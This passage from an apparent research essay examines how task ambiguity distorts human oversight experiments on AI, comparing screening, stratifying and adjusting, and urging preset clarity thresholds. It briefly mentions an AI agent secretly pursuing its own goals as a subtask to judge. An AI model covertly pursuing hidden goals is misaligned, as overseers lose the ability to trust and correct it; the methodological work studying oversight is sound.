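However, the total score is a poor measure of ambiguity. A task with a strict limit on the number of queries and an opponent that exploits mistakes would gain two points even if it had only one interpretation. Messier tasks also tended to be longer, and very few short tasks had a high score, so it is hard to separate the effect of messiness from that of length. Kwa and colleagues add that they chose features they expected to trouble the models of the time, which probably makes the effect look stronger than it is.

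One of their experiments suggests that vaguer instructions can affect people and models differently. They took a task that asked for a fact from "the AR report", removed the report's name from the instruction and replaced the file names with meaningless ones. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, while the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. In the original version the file was named "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the wrong name and then guessed. With about a hundred runs across both versions, chance could explain the increase. But the naming mismatch is also a plausible explanation, and it implies that a measure based on people's difficulties may not predict a model's difficulties.

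### Do the remaining tasks still matter?

Even a perfect screen can leave a set of tasks that is unrepresentative of real work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than economically valuable work, which often involves other people and standards that no program can check. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15 for messiness, higher than any task in their collection.

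The problem is more serious for oversight because most protocols, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, divide a task that is hard to supervise into subtasks and assume that one person can judge each of these clearly and correctly. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree, and a mistake could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

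If a study screens out such subtasks, the protocol's most doubtful assumption will hold for all the tasks that remain. The study would then show how well the protocol works when that assumption is true, which is worth knowing but shouldn't be reported as evidence about safety research in general.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that dividing a task can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is true. Interpretation counts could help answer it. Researchers could select ambiguous tasks, which are the most useful for this purpose, have people restate each task and its parts, and check whether they agree more about the parts.

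### What recent oversight experiments measure

A limited search of oversight experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured the ambiguity of each task. Several measured or varied other things that could affect judges:

- *Confirmation bias* (2025) ran two studies that built on the sandwiching trial. The second recruited more committed participants, let them search the internet and gave them fixed model outputs instead of a conversation. It made the last change to reduce ambiguity in the first study's findings, which is different from ambiguity in the tasks.
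- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 6.9 percent after they followed a debate between two AI systems, and fell by 1.3 percent after they consulted a single one.
- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent.
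- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared weak judges who followed a debate with weak judges who had one adviser or saw only the answer.

Recording prior beliefs shows whether judges start with the wrong answer, but not why. One judge may reject the claim "masks work" because they doubt the evidence that masks reduce infection, and another because they take "work" to mean complete protection. A debate could correct the first judge's belief but might only clarify the claim's meaning for the second. Both would count as an improvement in accuracy. Having judges write down what they take the claim to mean before the debate would help separate the two cases, and would take perhaps a minute per claim.

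### Screening, stratifying or adjusting

If the researchers in the earlier example know which 40 tasks are ambiguous, they can remove those tasks (screening), report results for ambiguous and unambiguous tasks separately (stratifying), or include ambiguity in a statistical model (adjusting).

Screening the 100 tasks down to the 60 clear ones raises the gap between the methods from 12 points to 20. It can also strengthen the evidence, even though fewer tasks remain. If each method produces one independent verdict per task, the 95 percent margin of error is about 13 points for all 100 tasks and 14 for the 60 clear ones. The 12-point gap is therefore consistent with no difference between the methods, but the 20-point gap isn't.

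Screening matters most when a study needs to measure very high reliability. METR (2026) explains that to estimate the longest tasks an AI system can complete 99 percent of the time, a study needs far fewer than 1 percent of its tasks to be faulty. If 2 percent are faulty, even a perfect system may never score above 98 percent, and its estimated task length at 99 percent reliability would be zero. The same applies to a study testing whether an oversight method catches 99 percent of errors.

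These benefits depend on an accurate measure. In the comparison by Nahum and colleagues, the best method that used only the instruction ranked an ambiguous input above an unambiguous one 63 percent of the time. If such a method's scores for clear and ambiguous tasks follow bell curves of equal width, the 40 highest-scoring tasks would include about 20 ambiguous tasks and 20 clear ones. Removing them would raise the gap only from 12 points to about 13. A measure that ranked such pairs correctly 90 percent of the time would raise it to about 17.

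A study that stratifies tasks reports both gaps, 20 points and 0, and keeps the information that screening discards. It would show, for example, whether a method helps people resolve ambiguity. Huang and colleagues' results support this approach because they include differences that a single overall ranking would have hidden. A system's advantage with complete instructions did not always persist when information was ambiguous or missing, and changing the software around a model could improve one model's success and reduce another's.

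The drawback is that smaller groups give less certain results. In the example, the gap of 0 on the 40 ambiguous tasks has a margin of error of 22 points, so method A could still be much better or worse there. The difference between the two gaps is also uncertain, at 20 ± 26 points. Showing that a method works differently on ambiguous tasks would take several times as many of them.

One way to get more ambiguous tasks is to create them from clear ones, which also keeps the subject matter similar across the groups. The new versions need checking. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a collection of ambiguous data-science tasks, had several verifiers apply the same checklist to each candidate and compared their decisions with a final, human-reviewed decision.

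Adjusting makes use of all the tasks and of finer differences between them, but the model has to allow ambiguity to change the gap. Simply adding ambiguity as another predictor would leave the estimate at 12 points, because both methods faced the same mixture of tasks. The model also needs an interaction term:

score = 70 + 20*M* − 20*G* − 20*MG*

Here *M* is 1 for method A and 0 for method B, and *G* is 1 for an ambiguous task and 0 for a clear one. The coefficient of *M* is the gap between the methods on clear tasks. With only two groups, this amounts to stratifying.

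With a continuous measure, the researcher could instead divide the observed gap by *s*, the probability that the participant and the expert share an interpretation. For tasks like the complaints one, 7.2 / 0.36 gives the correct answer of 20 points. But the result is very sensitive to errors in *s*. The unbiased estimate of *s* from the ten restatements was 29 percent, which would give 25 points. Under the second coder's grouping, the estimate was 16 percent, which would give 45. The adjusted gap is therefore better used as a check on the other results than as the main result.

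Another option is to remove the mismatch from the scoring. The participant writes down an interpretation before starting, and the expert gives a reference verdict under each of the four meanings of "first". Researchers then compare the participant's verdict with the reference verdict for the participant's own interpretation. This estimates how well people judge a task as they understand it, without discarding anything. But it takes more work, because each report needs up to four reference verdicts, and writing down an interpretation may change how participants judge.

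For most studies, stratifying is the safest default. The researcher can report the gap on clear tasks as the main result and include the ambiguous tasks separately, so that readers can see what screening would have hidden. Tasks with faulty scoring, however, can be removed without loss, because a test that rejects correct work measures nothing useful under any interpretation.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

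Whichever approach they choose, researchers should set the threshold for calling a task "clear" before they see any verdicts. Otherwise they can try several thresholds and report the one that makes their method look best. If two methods were equally good and five thresholds gave independent results, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one threshold showed a significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. In practice, different thresholds select many of the same tasks, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5 percent.

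Researchers can choose the threshold by how much of the gap between methods it preserves. If participants share the expert's interpretation with probability *s*, a task preserves about that fraction of the gap. Requiring *s* to be at least 0.8 would preserve at least 16 of the 20 points. With ten restatements per task, a task would count as clear if at least eight match the expert's interpretation.

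| True share who hold the expert's interpretation | Chance that at least 8 of 10 people match |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 93 percent |
| 70 percent | 38 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent |

The rule works well for tasks that are very clear or very ambiguous, but it often misclassifies those in between. With 25 people and a threshold of 20, the chance of calling the 70 percent task clear falls to 19 percent. A study that can't recruit 25 people could instead use three groups and put tasks with six or seven matches in the middle one.

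The plan should also specify who supplies the restatements, how finely the coders divide interpretations, and what happens when the coders disagree. QuALITY and SWE-bench Verified show how much the rule for disagreements matters, since a majority rule and a single-objection rule would treat many of the same tasks differently.

*Agreement Without Alignment* gives an example of committing to a plan in advance. Its researchers split the data with a recorded random seed and extracted the human labels for the main evaluation only after sealing the final plan. Before then, they made some changes, such as replacing a model judge that had failed a formatting check. They later found that the system for submitting requests had caused the failure, but because they had replaced the judge before extracting the labels, they could not have chosen the replacement for its effect on the results.

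Researchers can publish the individual ratings with their results. OpenAI released its developers' annotations for all the tasks they screened, including those it removed. Anyone who thinks it is too strict to remove a task when one of three developers objects can apply a different threshold and see whether the conclusions change.
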